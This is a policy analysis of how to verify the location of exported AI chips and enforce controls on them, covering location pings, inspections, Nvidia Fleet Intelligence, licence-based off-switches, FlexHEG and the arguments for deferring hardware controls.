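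On arrival, inspectors need to check more than a chip's serial number label, which is easy to copy. They can have the chip sign a challenge with its private key. If they suspect a decoy with a stolen key, they can also give it a computation that only a working chip of that model could finish in the time allowed.

Tamper-evident seals let inspectors rely on an earlier count. Nobody should be able to remove and replace such a seal without leaving a mark. An inspector counts the chips in a server, closes the case with a numbered seal and records the number. If the same seal is intact six months later, the chips are probably still inside, and the inspector can skip the recount. With eight chips per server, the whole site would need 1,250 seals. Unlike pings, seals also work on crates in a warehouse.

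Seals are less well suited to a working data centre, because technicians open servers to replace faulty parts and every repair breaks a seal. If they opened 5% of the servers in a year, inspectors would find more than 60 broken seals, most or all of them from legitimate repairs. The company could film each repair or have an auditor reseal the case, but that adds cost and delay. Inspectors would also learn only at their next visit that someone had opened a case since the last one, and by then the chips may have been gone for months.

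### The comparison with nuclear material

People often compare checks on the location and number of chips with nuclear safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that states have not diverted uranium or plutonium to weapons. In both systems, operators keep accounts, and inspectors check samples and put seals on containers.

Chips are easier to count than plutonium. A plant that processes plutonium holds much of it as powder or liquid, and every measurement has some error, so the recorded and measured amounts seldom match exactly, even when nobody has stolen any. Chips are separate items, each with its own identity, so if the register lists 10,000 and inspectors find 9,999, one chip is missing.

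It is less clear how many missing chips should matter. The IAEA plans its inspections around a "significant quantity", which for plutonium is 8 kg, roughly what a state would need for a first bomb. There is no such figure for AI chips. Twenty chips are too few to train a frontier model, but 20 missing from each of 500 sites add up to 10,000. Someone has to choose the number, and a smaller one requires more checks. In the table above, looking for 20 missing chips takes about nine times as many checks as looking for 200. A loss of chips also matters less over time, because newer chips overtake old ones within a few years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for far longer.

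Accounting for chips provides less assurance against misuse than accounting for nuclear material. A state cannot make a bomb with plutonium that stays under seal in another country, so good nuclear accounts are strong evidence that nobody is misusing the declared material. But a barred customer can rent chips and use them remotely, so good chip accounts don't show that nobody is misusing the chips.

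### Pings first, then a few inspectors

CSET's Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared ways to verify chip location and judged pings and physical inspections the best. Their cost-benefit analysis found pings more cost-effective. They concluded that the most effective approach would probably be a ping system supplemented by a small number of inspections.

Most of the cost of a ping system is in the servers and software, so pinging another thousand chips costs almost nothing more, whereas inspectors have to travel to every new site and make repeat visits. IAPS estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. That is less than $100 per chip for the 10,000 Malaysian chips alone, and less than $10 per chip for 100,000 chips. The estimate covers only the timing system, and a real programme would also have to pay people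 to keep the register and follow up alarms.

A software system also avoids changes to manufacturing. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes Erik Wood of the chipmaker Infineon, who in 2020 looked into embedding location tracking through special secure rooms at a subcontractor. He found that it would turn a $2 microcontroller into a $5 one, and Infineon relied on cryptographic identification instead. An extra $3 would hardly matter on an AI chip that sells for tens of thousands of dollars, but new production steps would take time and would not add tracking to chips already sold.

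Avellar, also writing for IAPS, asks what could be ready in about a year and proposes much the same scheme as CSET. Pings would be used first to detect anomalies, and an anomaly would lead to a video check or a visit. In a video check, an auditor directs someone with a camera around the site. This costs less than a visit, but the holder could stage the scene or generate the video with AI. Avellar would therefore keep physical visits for high-risk exports.

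At the Malaysian site, for example, the register might list 10,000 chips, of which 9,700 reply quickly enough to rule out their being in China. Another 100 reply too slowly to rule it out, and 200 have not replied for a month. The company says that 180 of those 200 are in a storeroom awaiting repair and that it has sold the other 20 to a permitted buyer. BIS can ask for a video of the storeroom, check the sale with the buyer and have the company move the slow chips to a better connection. If these checks leave doubts about where any of the chips are, BIS sends someone to inspect in person.

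Inspectors should also visit some sites where everything looks fine, because a decoy with a stolen key produces no anomaly. If 2% of the 9,700 good replies came from decoys, about 150 random checks would probably expose one. The best reason for CSET's few inspections is that they test the one assumption pings cannot, that no keys have been extracted. Smugglers would also know that they could be caught even if they extracted keys.

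It is less clear who would make the visits. Avellar describes BIS as short of money and using outdated technology. The administration has requested $450 million for the bureau for fiscal year 2027, which she thinks would not fully close the gap. She suggests that the exporting company or independent auditors accredited by BIS could make the visits instead. But an exporter has a clear incentive to overlook violations by its own customers, and no system for accrediting auditors exists yet.

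### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence already does part of this, though Nvidia presents it mainly as a way for data-centre operators to keep track of their machines. The operator installs a small program, called an agent, on each server. The agent sends readings of the chips' power use, temperature, faults and network activity to a cloud service run by Nvidia. The operator sees an inventory of its chips, grouped by location, with alerts when something goes wrong. Once a day, or on demand, the service also checks the chips' signed measurements against the values Nvidia expects. Fleet Intelligence is free, and Nvidia publishes the agent's code.

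The service became generally available in May 2026, and on 30 November Nvidia made it compulsory for cloud firms outside the United States that specialise in renting out AI chips ("neoclouds"). According to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026), customers will be able to use it to verify the identity and location of their equipment when BIS audits them. Nobody outside Nvidia yet knows when the requirement starts, which chip generations it covers or what happens to a firm that refuses. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* adds that Nvidia will carry out physical checks at customers' sites after delivery. As announced, the service and the physical checks together are close to the combination that CSET recommends.

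The requirement extends an earlier, narrower one. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a Bloomberg report that cloud firms in the region had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, a status that brings preferred access to chips. Enrolment was otherwise voluntary, and Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer. The November rule would cover the Malaysian company if it rents out its chips as a neocloud, but apparently not if it uses them all itself.

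Nvidia says that Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, ten times the number at the Malaysian site. A company spokesperson quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network* refers to "tens of millions of GPUs in service in approved countries". If that means 20 million, the service covers about 0.5% of them. The larger figure may include GPUs that are not subject to export controls, so the share of controlled chips covered could be much higher. The service counts only chips whose holders have enrolled, and smugglers have every reason not to enrol.

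It is unclear how the service establishes location. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* cites an Nvidia official who said before the release that the software would use communication delays with Nvidia's servers. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), drawing on The Register, lists network delay among the readings that the chip's certificate signs. But Nvidia's technical introduction describes no timing check, and TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) says the company has not specified how it will verify location in audits.

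The value of the location evidence depends on how it is obtained. If Nvidia's server sends the challenge and times the reply on its own clock, the bound on the chip's distance holds. If the agent measures and reports the delay, the chip's holder can alter the agent, whose code is public, to report any number. A chip's signature on that number would show which chip signed it, but not whether the number was true. If the location is simply the one the operator entered when enrolling the servers, the service checks the chips' identities well but only records where the operator says they are.

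### Which existing chips software can cover

In its first paper, IAPS expected that timing-based location checks would probably need no new hardware, and Avellar also builds on the attestation that chips already have. They are right about recent Nvidia chips, but older generations are harder.

| Generation | Works with Fleet Intelligence | Fleet Intelligence checks signed replies | Hardware can sign replies |
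|---|---|---|---|
| Vera Rubin | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Blackwell (B200, B300) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Hopper (H100, H200) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Ampere (A100) | Not listed | No | No confidential-computing attestation |

Software alone is enough to make Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips support location checks. The chips can sign messages, Nvidia's service already checks their signatures, and a timing check needs only servers in suitable places.

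Hopper chips have the keys too, as the earlier work on the H100 showed, but Fleet Intelligence gives their owners monitoring without attestation. The inventory therefore relies on software that the holder controls to report each H100. The hardware does not prevent attestation, so Nvidia could add it with an update, or another verifier could collect the H100's signed replies itself. If the Malaysian company's 10,000 chips are H100s, Nvidia's current product does not verify them securely.

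Ampere chips came before Nvidia's confidential computing. TRT World reported that Nvidia was exploring support for both Hopper and Ampere, but Nvidia's May 2026 list of supported chips goes back only to Hopper. A program on an A100 server could still answer pings, and the delay would show roughly where it was running. But without a signature from the chip, the holder could run the same program on any cheap computer in Malaysia. BIS would therefore have to track Ampere chips with a register, seals and visits.

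## Operating licences and off-switches

Suppose the pings, register and inspections all work, and BIS learns that 500 of the Malaysian company's chips are now in Shenzhen. BIS can fine the company and refuse it further exports, but it can't seize the chips, and they will keep running for whoever bought them. Operating licences could stop the chips, because BIS could decline to renew their licences.

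Licences would also give a chip's holder a reason to answer challenges, and CNAS suggests using them when the user refuses a legally required check.

A licence has to expire because a smuggler could block a stop signal by keeping the chip offline. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) concludes that expiry is the only reliable form of remote off-switch, since the owner ultimately controls what information reaches the chip.

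### How a chip uses up its licence

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, describes a licence that works as follows.

1. When the chip powers on, its usage allowance is zero. It generates a random number.
2. The owner passes the number to the authority that issues licences.
3. If the authority approves, it signs a licence that is valid only for that number and permits a set amount of use.
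4. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key and adds the permitted amount to its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance. When it reaches zero, the chip stops until it receives another licence.

The random number prevents the owner from using one licence twice, as a nonce prevents the replay of an old attestation, but here the chip chooses the number and the authority signs it. The chip stores only the authority's public key, so a thief who opened it would find no key that could sign licences. A request would also need evidence of the chip's identity, such as a signed attestation, so that the authority knows which chip it is licensing.

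Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, proposed an earlier design in which a firmware update would add a licence check to chips already in use. Each licence specifies one chip, a serial number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor's work. The chip accepts a licence only if its serial number is higher than the last one it used. His example licence permits 10^15 cycles, which a chip running at 1.7 billion cycles a second would use up in just under a week.

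Petrie estimated that a proof of concept would take three months and a more robust version six. Based on Nvidia's documents, the H100 appeared to him to have the necessary security features already. He thought a licence check would probably be simpler to build than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia added to some chips in 2021, because it doesn't have to detect what the chip is computing. He accepted that physical attacks could defeat a firmware version, though they might be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips.

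Under the firmware design, owners could store several licences so that their work isn't interrupted, but they could also hoard them in case the authority stops issuing more. Petrie proposes that the authority ask for signed evidence that a chip has used its old licences before it sends new ones. The 2025 design makes hoarding harder because switching the chip off clears its allowance. A chip unplugged in Malaysia and shipped to Shenzhen would arrive with no allowance left. For the same reason, a power cut at the Malaysian site would leave all 10,000 chips waiting for new licences.

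A licence does not help BIS find the 500 missing chips. If BIS automatically renewed the licence for every chip on its register, it would keep licensing the missing ones until a ping or an inspector showed that they were gone. BIS could also refuse renewals because the company was renting chips to a barred customer, but it would have to learn about the customer some other way. Unless it knew which chips that customer was using, it would have to stop other customers' work too.

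### Thousands of off-switches in one chip

A firmware licence depends on one check, and anyone who defeats it can use the whole chip without a licence. Petrie's 2025 design spreads thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, throughout the chip. Each has its own random number generator, signature checker and usage allowance, and each controls a small but essential job, such as choosing where data goes. If a block has no licence, it stops doing that job and the chip's calculations go wrong.

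To use the chip without permission, someone would therefore have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the surrounding circuits. Petrie argues that this design reverses the usual situation in computer security, where the defender has to succeed every time and the attacker only once.

The blocks would take up little space. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would need at most 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an H100. Licensing blocks would take more signatures than licensing whole chips, since every block needs its own. In one calculation, Petrie assumes 1,000 blocks per chip and two licences a day for each block. At that rate the Malaysian site would need 20 million signatures a day, or about 230 a second. Ordinary servers could produce them, but would have to keep doing so for as long as the chips were in use.

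Petrie mainly aims to stop a secret project with about $1 billion to spend from unlocking 10,000 or more chips. He treats stopping a state that works openly on chips it holds as a more ambitious goal. Redundancy helps less if all the blocks share a flaw, so he suggests mixing several designs, including some that use no cryptography. It doesn't help if someone steals the authority's private key, because every block would accept the thief's licences. Giving each batch of chips a different key would limit the damage.

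So many blocks could also make honest owners' chips less reliable. If each of a chip's 10,000 blocks had a one-in-a-million chance of failing in a given year, about 1% of chips would lose a block annually. At the Malaysian site that would be 100 chips a year, and each might become useless unless it could work around the fault.

Petrie's paper contains a design and an analysis of possible attacks. In April 2026, Ansari classed the design as still requiring research and development, his category for mechanisms that are plausible but lack working prototypes. He also sees a weakness in spreading the blocks across the chip, since no single protective boundary surrounds them.

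A different kind of off-switch is slightly further developed. In *Hardware-Enforced AI Kill-Switch via Trusted Monitor*, a Princeton undergraduate thesis, Forzani (2026) wrote and tested circuit descriptions for two graphics processors, TinyGPU and VortexGPU. When the circuit receives an authenticated signal from a trusted monitor, it slows or disables the processor. The added circuit would take up less than a millionth of a chip's area and checks a signal in about 1,376 clock cycles. Forzani wanted a control that an AI system couldn't bypass in software. This could suit an operator who wants to be able to stop its own system, but it would not stop a smuggler, because it works only if a signal arrives.

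### A supervising processor in a sealed enclosure

An operating licence controls whether a chip runs, regardless of what it is computing. Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEG), a concept developed by David Dalrymple, would let the hardware apply rules to the computation itself. The AI chip and its memory would share a sealed enclosure with a second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data and instructions going in or out would pass through the guarantee processor. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would wipe the keys inside and could also blow fuses to disable the AI chip permanently. This tamper response would be separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody could trigger it remotely.

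Suppose a rule limits each model to 10^25 training operations. Three groups of chips contribute 3 × 10^24, 4 × 10^24 and 2 × 10^24 operations to a model. Each guarantee processor attaches a signed receipt to the results it passes on, and the next processor adds up the receipts, which come to 9 × 10^24. If a further step would take the total past 10^25, the processor blocks it. The developer can also prove to an outsider that the model stayed under the limit without revealing the exact total or anything else about the training.

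A limit on the size or method of training could catch some of the lawful but dangerous training that a custody check misses, if that training happened to fall outside the limit, but it could not detect intent. Petrie and colleagues give the example of chips used to search for vulnerabilities in a computer system. The guarantee processor can't determine whether the user means to repair the vulnerabilities or exploit them.

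A 2024 memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, said that checking rules inside the device would remove the need for chip registries, location checks and even human inspections. Eight months later, Petrie, Aarne, Dalrymple and Nora Ammann judged key parts of this probably infeasible for early versions. They reasoned that nobody could justifiably trust the hardware to be flawless before it had been widely used, so inspectors would have to visit occasionally and would need a registry to know where to go.

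### What FlexHEG's developers have built

The memo projected that a consolidated research effort could demonstrate "compelling prototypes" by the end of 2025. It graded the parts on the technology readiness scale, which runs from 1 for a basic idea to 9 for a proven product. The parts ranged from 2 to 6, and the target was at least 7 for every part by the end of the effort.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, reported that work had already begun on a simpler device, a proof of concept to be built from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit. They intended it as a starting point for other researchers and for discussion, and didn't intend it to meet all the security requirements.

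In an undated entry in the PL Network directory, a team working on tamper-proof hardware that enforces policies says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, but it gives no test results. Other evidence suggests that a convincing prototype was still some way off. In a February 2025 talk, *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) divided the engineering into six problems and said that they were not all completely solved. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, later published an essay proposing a three-year programme of about $30 million, whose first stage would produce a mature prototype at readiness level 5 or 6. The memo had wanted a higher level by the end of 2025. The essay's author had also worked on the FlexHEG reports.

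In April 2026 Ansari still put FlexHEG in the same research stage as Petrie's security blocks. He thinks one enclosed processor is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks. But it creates a single point of failure, and nobody had published how much it would slow the chip down. The same month, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) listed tamper-proof enclosures among proposed solutions in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, and designed a system that doesn't need them. They argued that two rival parties would struggle to trust the same processor because someone could alter it during design or manufacture.

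The memo's schedule appears to have slipped. By spring 2026 developers had given demonstrations, but the public evidence did not establish that any device could enforce rules against a determined holder. The forecast was conditional on a consolidated effort, which IFP was still asking for after the 2025 reports came out.

### Who signs the licences

A chip stops working if its licence isn't renewed, so the licensing authority can shut down a site by not renewing the licences for its chips. Whoever is chosen as the authority has this power over the Malaysian company.

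If *one government* signs, and it is the United States, BIS could stop all 10,000 chips by refusing to renew. A president could order BIS to refuse, perhaps to gain an advantage in an unrelated trade dispute. Malaysia would have no say, although the data centre is on its territory. An official could cause the same shutdown by entering the wrong site number. If a budget dispute closed the licensing office, the chips would stop as their allowances ran out.

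If *the manufacturer* signs, Nvidia could stop the chips in a dispute over payment, or let licences for an old generation lapse so that customers had to buy a new one. A mistake in its database could affect customers in many countries at once. Even then, the US government might order Nvidia to withhold licences. If Nvidia went bankrupt, someone would have to take over its signing key before the last licences ran out. Petrie thinks manufacturers should probably not decide who gets a licence, because they have a conflict of interest. He worries that they would be too lenient, since refusing customers brings bad publicity. He would let them use their existing servers to distribute licences that a regulator had approved.

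Under the firmware design, Nvidia would have ultimate control over licensing even if BIS signed every licence, because Nvidia signs the firmware that contains BIS's public key. If BIS lost its private key, Nvidia could release an update that recognised a new one, but owners would have to trust Nvidia not to misuse this power. Petrie's 2025 design builds the authority's public key into the circuit at the factory, so nobody can change it later. That protects owners from someone secretly changing the authority, but if every copy of the private key were destroyed, the chips would never run again. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups in several places.

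A *group of parties* could share the power, with the chip accepting a licence only if a set number of them had signed it. This makes it harder for one member to license a smuggled chip, but it can make it easier for one member to shut down a lawful site. If k of n members must sign, the chips stop when n − k + 1 of them refuse. For a group of five:

| Signatures the chip needs | Refusals that would stop the site | Members needed to license a smuggled chip |
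|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 |

Requiring all five signatures would give every member a veto over the Malaysian company. The company would be better off depending on a single government, because it would then have only one party to satisfy. If three of the five signatures are enough, no single member can stop the site or license a smuggled chip, and licences can still be issued if two members disappear.

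The number of signatures required also affects how often the system fails by accident. Suppose each of five members is unable to sign on 1% of days, for unrelated reasons. A system that relied on a single signer would fail on about four days a year. If all five had to sign, it would fail on about 18 days a year. If any three were enough, it would fail on about one day in 100,000. But governments don't act independently in a crisis, and three allies might well refuse to sign on the same day for the same reason.

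FlexHEG would raise the same question about its rules. The 2024 interim report proposed that a set number of parties must sign each firmware update, and that a chip should stop if it went, say, three months without one. Requiring several signatures makes it hard for one government to impose a new rule. But if the parties couldn't agree on any update, every chip would eventually stop, so the design also needs a fallback.

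Some proposals replace the signed licence with a location check. The chip pings trusted servers and restricts itself if it can't confirm that it is in a permitted location. Whoever runs the servers can then shut the chip down. Petrie and colleagues suggest making the pings anonymous so that a server can't single out one company's chips. They also suggest having chips accept servers run by several states.

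### Allowing time to correct a mistake

If the Malaysian company's chips earn $2 an hour each, a day's stoppage costs it $480,000. The authority can reduce this risk by renewing licences early. Suppose licences last 30 days of continuous use and the authority renews them when ten days remain. If it refuses by mistake, or its servers fail, the company has ten days to get the problem fixed. But a chip moved to Shenzhen just after a renewal could run for up to 40 days if it keeps its unused allowance while the power is off. Daily licences would stop it much sooner, but would leave honest owners almost no time to appeal.

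Spreading out the renewal dates also helps. If one-thirtieth of the licences expired each day and none were renewed early, a day's outage would stop about 333 chips instead of 10,000. Petrie also proposes emergency routes for delivering licences, such as satellite links or hand-carried storage devices. These would matter most after a power cut, when chips of his 2025 design would have no allowance left, however long their licences had been.

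### Arguments over the power to stop chips

The case for enforcing rules through the chips themselves rests on holders whom punishment can't reach. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, compare advance controls such as chip licensing to payroll tax, which employers withhold before paying workers. Fines are more like a later demand for unpaid tax, and a buyer in Shenzhen can ignore an American fine. Petrie and colleagues add that terrorist groups may not care about punishment at all. If a single training run could do irreversible harm, a penalty would come too late even if the offender paid it.

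Sceptics can reply that these holders are also the most likely to break the lock. As with attestation, they physically possess the chips, and O'Gara and colleagues list protection against state-level attackers as an open challenge. An imperfect lock could still be useful against ordinary smugglers, who have to make a profit on each chip. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) favour chips that disable themselves if they are tampered with, if they are moved without authorisation or if their licence expires. They claim only that this would reduce the expected number of working smuggled chips, and they would also keep export controls.

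The main objection is that an off-switch creates a single point of failure and a means of coercion. A government that can stop diverted chips can also stop lawful ones, which hospitals or banks may depend on. An enemy could try to cause a shutdown by destroying the signing keys or cutting the authority's communications. Foreign buyers have reason to worry about such a power, and Chinese officials already suspect American chips of containing backdoors. The US Chip Security Act would bar the government from requiring kill switches.

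Supporters answer that good design can limit the power. Several parties can share the signing, and backups can protect the keys. FlexHEG could also be set up to verify claims without enforcing any rule. Petrie and colleagues say this version would give states no new coercive power. It addresses the worry about coercion well, but it could not stop the 500 chips in Shenzhen.

A compromise is to let an unlicensed chip keep working in a limited way. Petrie and colleagues call this a baseline ruleset and compare it to a bill of rights. It might permit only small clusters, or only particular programs that the authorities had signed as safe. A company that lost its licence by mistake could then continue some of its work, but so could a smuggler. If the baseline allowed clusters of 64 chips, the buyer in Shenzhen could divide the 500 chips into eight groups and use them to run finished models, though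 not to train a large one. The baseline would also be hard to correct, because owners could refuse any stricter update, so a loophole might stay open for as long as the chips lasted.

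## The arguments for deferring hardware controls and for starting early

The case for waiting before anyone puts new controls into AI chips rests on four premises:

- The hardware is not yet secure against an owner who can open it.
- Cheaper means, such as customer checks, more inspectors and rewards for informants, would do most of the work.
- The controls do harm of their own, through new vulnerabilities, lost sales and distrust.
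- Waiting costs little, because governments can have the controls built when they need them.

All four arguments for deferral have some evidence behind them, but they count against different controls. The claim that little is lost by waiting is wrong for any control that needs a redesigned chip.

### Security against the owner

Ansari grades his twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale. He rates a mechanism "currently deployable" if a working prototype or product exists, "near-term" if it needs engineering but no basic research, "requires R&D" if it is plausible but has no working prototype, and "speculative" if it is only a concept. The table gives his ratings for the mechanisms closest to custody.

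| Mechanism | Rating |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Currently deployable |
| Chip registry | Near-term |
| Location checks by timing, in software | Near-term |
| Location checks in hardware that strongly resists tampering | Requires R&D |
| Attestation for ordinary cloud customers | Near-term |
| Attestation that withstands a state holding the chip | Requires R&D |
| Off-switches and licences enforced by the chip | Requires R&D |
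| Joint control of training runs by several parties | Speculative |

These ratings support the premise for off-switches, but they give little reason to defer a registry or inspections, which don't depend on a secret inside the chip. The ratings are also one person's reading of the published literature. Ansari took the more conservative view where sources disagreed, and he accepts that chipmakers or intelligence agencies may have got further in private. One of his inputs, that Nvidia's confidential computing can't yet protect several chips working together, looks out of date because Blackwell servers can do this.

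The best reply to the premise is that a control can be useful even if it can be broken. Ansari distinguishes three kinds of attacker. A commercial firm would mostly try to exploit software flaws, and signed firmware prevents much of this. A well-funded group could buy equipment that reads secrets from a chip's power use or disturbs its voltage while it checks a licence. A state could rewire individual circuits with an ion beam, but would struggle to do that to thousands of chips. He concludes that breaking the control should cost firms and private groups more than obeying it, and that an attack by a state should leave evidence an inspector can find.

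Whether a control meets that standard depends heavily on whether the attacker has to repeat the work for every chip. If $2 million of laboratory work produced a software trick that unlocked any H100, the cost would be $4,000 per chip for 500 chips and $200 per chip for 10,000. A smuggler could easily afford either amount on a chip worth tens of thousands of dollars. If every chip instead took $20,000 of laboratory time, unlocking 500 would cost $10 million, and many smugglers would give up smuggling chips.

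Ansari is more worried about a state that plants a backdoor during design or manufacture, because a single backdoor would affect every chip in a production run. He also doubts that Petrie's security blocks can stay as small as 40,000 transistors once designers add protection against power and voltage attacks. Researchers can settle such doubts only by building and attacking prototypes, so weak security is a poor reason to put off research.

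### Inspectors, customer checks and informants

BIS is small for the job it has. In *FY27 BIS Budget*, his testimony to Congress as head of the bureau, Kessler (2026) said that its enforcement officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. He thought the enforcement unit should be "orders of magnitude larger". The table combines his figures with bureau-wide figures from Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)*.

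| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole bureau | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement unit | $122 million | $301 million |
| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials overseas | 25 | 65 |

If 40 more officials overseas each inspected one site a week for 40 weeks a year, they would make 1,600 visits, enough to inspect more than 500 sites three times each. Their other duties would reduce that number, but adding these officials would still be a serious alternative to redesigning chips.

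But Congress may not pay for all of it. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked for $303 million and 830 positions for 2026, according to its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), and received $68 million less. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* summarises a bill that would provide $414.2 million for 2027.

New funding would also have to produce investigators who spend their time on investigations. RedState's *New Revelations About Lutnick's Security Detail Put Commerce's Priorities Under Scrutiny* (2026) relays a report in The Atlantic that the Commerce Department had assigned BIS agents to guard its secretary, Howard Lutnick, typically three or four at a time. The department acknowledged temporary assignments and cited threats against him. Former officials also told CBS News that up to 50 skilled employees had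 left the department in 18 months.

Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026) reports Lutnick's argument that fines would cover the cost of new agents. Three settlements that Kessler lists total $383 million, more than the enforcement unit's requested budget. But they came from Applied Materials, Cadence and Bosch, established companies that could pay, and none of the cases concerned AI chips. A shell company set up to smuggle 500 chips may have no money left to pay a fine.

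Rewards for informants could lead people inside such companies to report them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) recommends copying the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which pays informants 10–30% of the resulting penalty. For a $95 million penalty like Cadence's, the reward would be between $9.5 million and $28.5 million. The scheme needs no change to any chip, so it would cover chips already installed at once. It also works better against bigger operations. If 20 people know about a diversion and each independently has a 5% chance of reporting it, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. With 100 people, the chance is over 99%.

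Customer checks, by contrast, can catch a barred company renting chips that never move. Ansari rates them near-term. But a customer that one provider turns away can split its work among several others, and the checks don't cover companies that use their own chips.

These alternatives are a good reason to defer off-switches, because governments have not yet tried enforcing the rules with enough staff. They are a weak argument against timing checks, which cost even less. The requested increase for enforcement is $179 million a year, while *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimates that a worldwide network of timing servers would cost $2.5–12.5 million a year. Inspectors could also use the timing results to decide where to go.

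Rahman rates a reward programme for informants as highly effective against private groups but weak against states, since one country's programme can't easily reach insiders at another state's secret site. He rates a registry with location checks "high" against private groups and "medium" against states. Grunewald and Fist, in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, recommend combining rewards, reporting duties, software location checks and more money for BIS.

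### Vulnerabilities, lost sales and distrust

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, which opposes government backdoors in encryption, argues that location checks would make American chips less secure. American hospitals and military contractors buy the same chip models that go to Malaysia. An attacker who found a flaw in the checking mechanism might use it to locate sensitive computers or disable them. The flaw could remain in old chips for years after the law requiring the mechanism changed.

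The main precedent behind the argument for deferral is the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency developed in 1993 with built-in government access. The next year, a researcher at AT&T found a major flaw in the access mechanism. Only one commercial phone ever used the chip. The episode is a good reason for caution about features that give a third party power over a device. It is weaker evidence against checking a chip's location through a timed, signed reply. Recent Nvidia chips already have the keys and firmware for signing, and the reply gives nobody access to the chip's data or the power to stop the chip. The location records would still need protecting.

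CSIS expects hardware controls to lead some chip buyers to look for more neutral suppliers, perhaps in Europe or Israel. It compares them to Spain, Portugal and Switzerland, which have reconsidered or backed away from buying the American F-35 fighter. Their concerns included rising costs and American control through the aircraft's software. But CSIS doesn't estimate how many chip buyers would look elsewhere, and those who want to train a large model have few good substitutes for Nvidia.

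Distrust is most obvious in China, where Nvidia has already lost much of its business for other reasons. Eastland reports that the company has told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips to the region in the three months to October 2026. A location check would therefore put relatively little Chinese revenue at risk. Customers in South-east Asia, the Gulf and Europe matter more to this argument, but there is little evidence about them.

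Chinese officials also voiced suspicion before any control was mandatory. In July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor security risks" in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market. According to CSIS, the regulator cited claims by American experts that such chips could reveal a user's location or be disabled remotely. Nvidia denied that the chip had a backdoor. When Nvidia later developed its optional location software, TRT World reported a similar objection from Beijing.

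The regulator may also have had a commercial motive. It acted weeks after the United States allowed H20 sales to resume, and China has used earlier American controls to justify heavy investment in its own chipmakers. Either way, the episode weakens the idea that governments can avoid distrust just by leaving a control switched off, because Nvidia had to answer for a feature that it said did not exist. Publishing a control's design and letting outsiders test it might reduce distrust, but it would not satisfy a government that wants its companies to buy Chinese chips.

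### How long a new feature takes to matter

Waiting has little downside for some controls, such as timing checks on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, which need only software and servers. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could comply with the act. They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account.

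A feature that needs new circuits is different, because it reaches only the chips made after the change. Suppose that from a certain date every new AI chip has the feature, that total computing capacity doubles each year, and that nobody retires an old chip. After t years, total capacity is 2^t times what it was at the start. The old chips still provide the original amount, so

share of capacity with the feature = 1 − 2^(−t).

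That gives a share of half after one year, three-quarters after two and 90% after about 3.3. If capacity instead grows by a factor of g each year, the share after t years is 1 − g^(−t), which reaches 90% after ln 10 ÷ ln g years.

A better estimate of g has to combine improvements in chips with growth in spending. Rahman cites figures from the research group Epoch AI showing that the computing power a dollar buys has grown 1.37-fold a year, and the cost of training frontier models 3.5-fold a year. Total spending on chips has probably grown more slowly than frontier training costs, which reflect only the most expensive projects. The table shows how much this matters.

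| Growth in spending on chips | Growth in capacity per year | Time to cover half | Time to cover 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.37-fold | 2.2 years | 7.3 years |
| 46% a year | 2-fold | 1 year | 3.3 years |
| 75% a year | 2.4-fold | 0.8 years | 2.6 years |
| 3.5-fold a year | 4.8-fold | 0.4 years | 1.5 years |

A spending boom therefore helps a new feature spread. If spending did not grow, the old chips would still provide about a tenth of capacity after seven years. Retiring old chips also helps. If owners had scrapped half of the old capacity by the time the feature reached 90% of capacity, the uncovered share would be about 5% instead of 10%.

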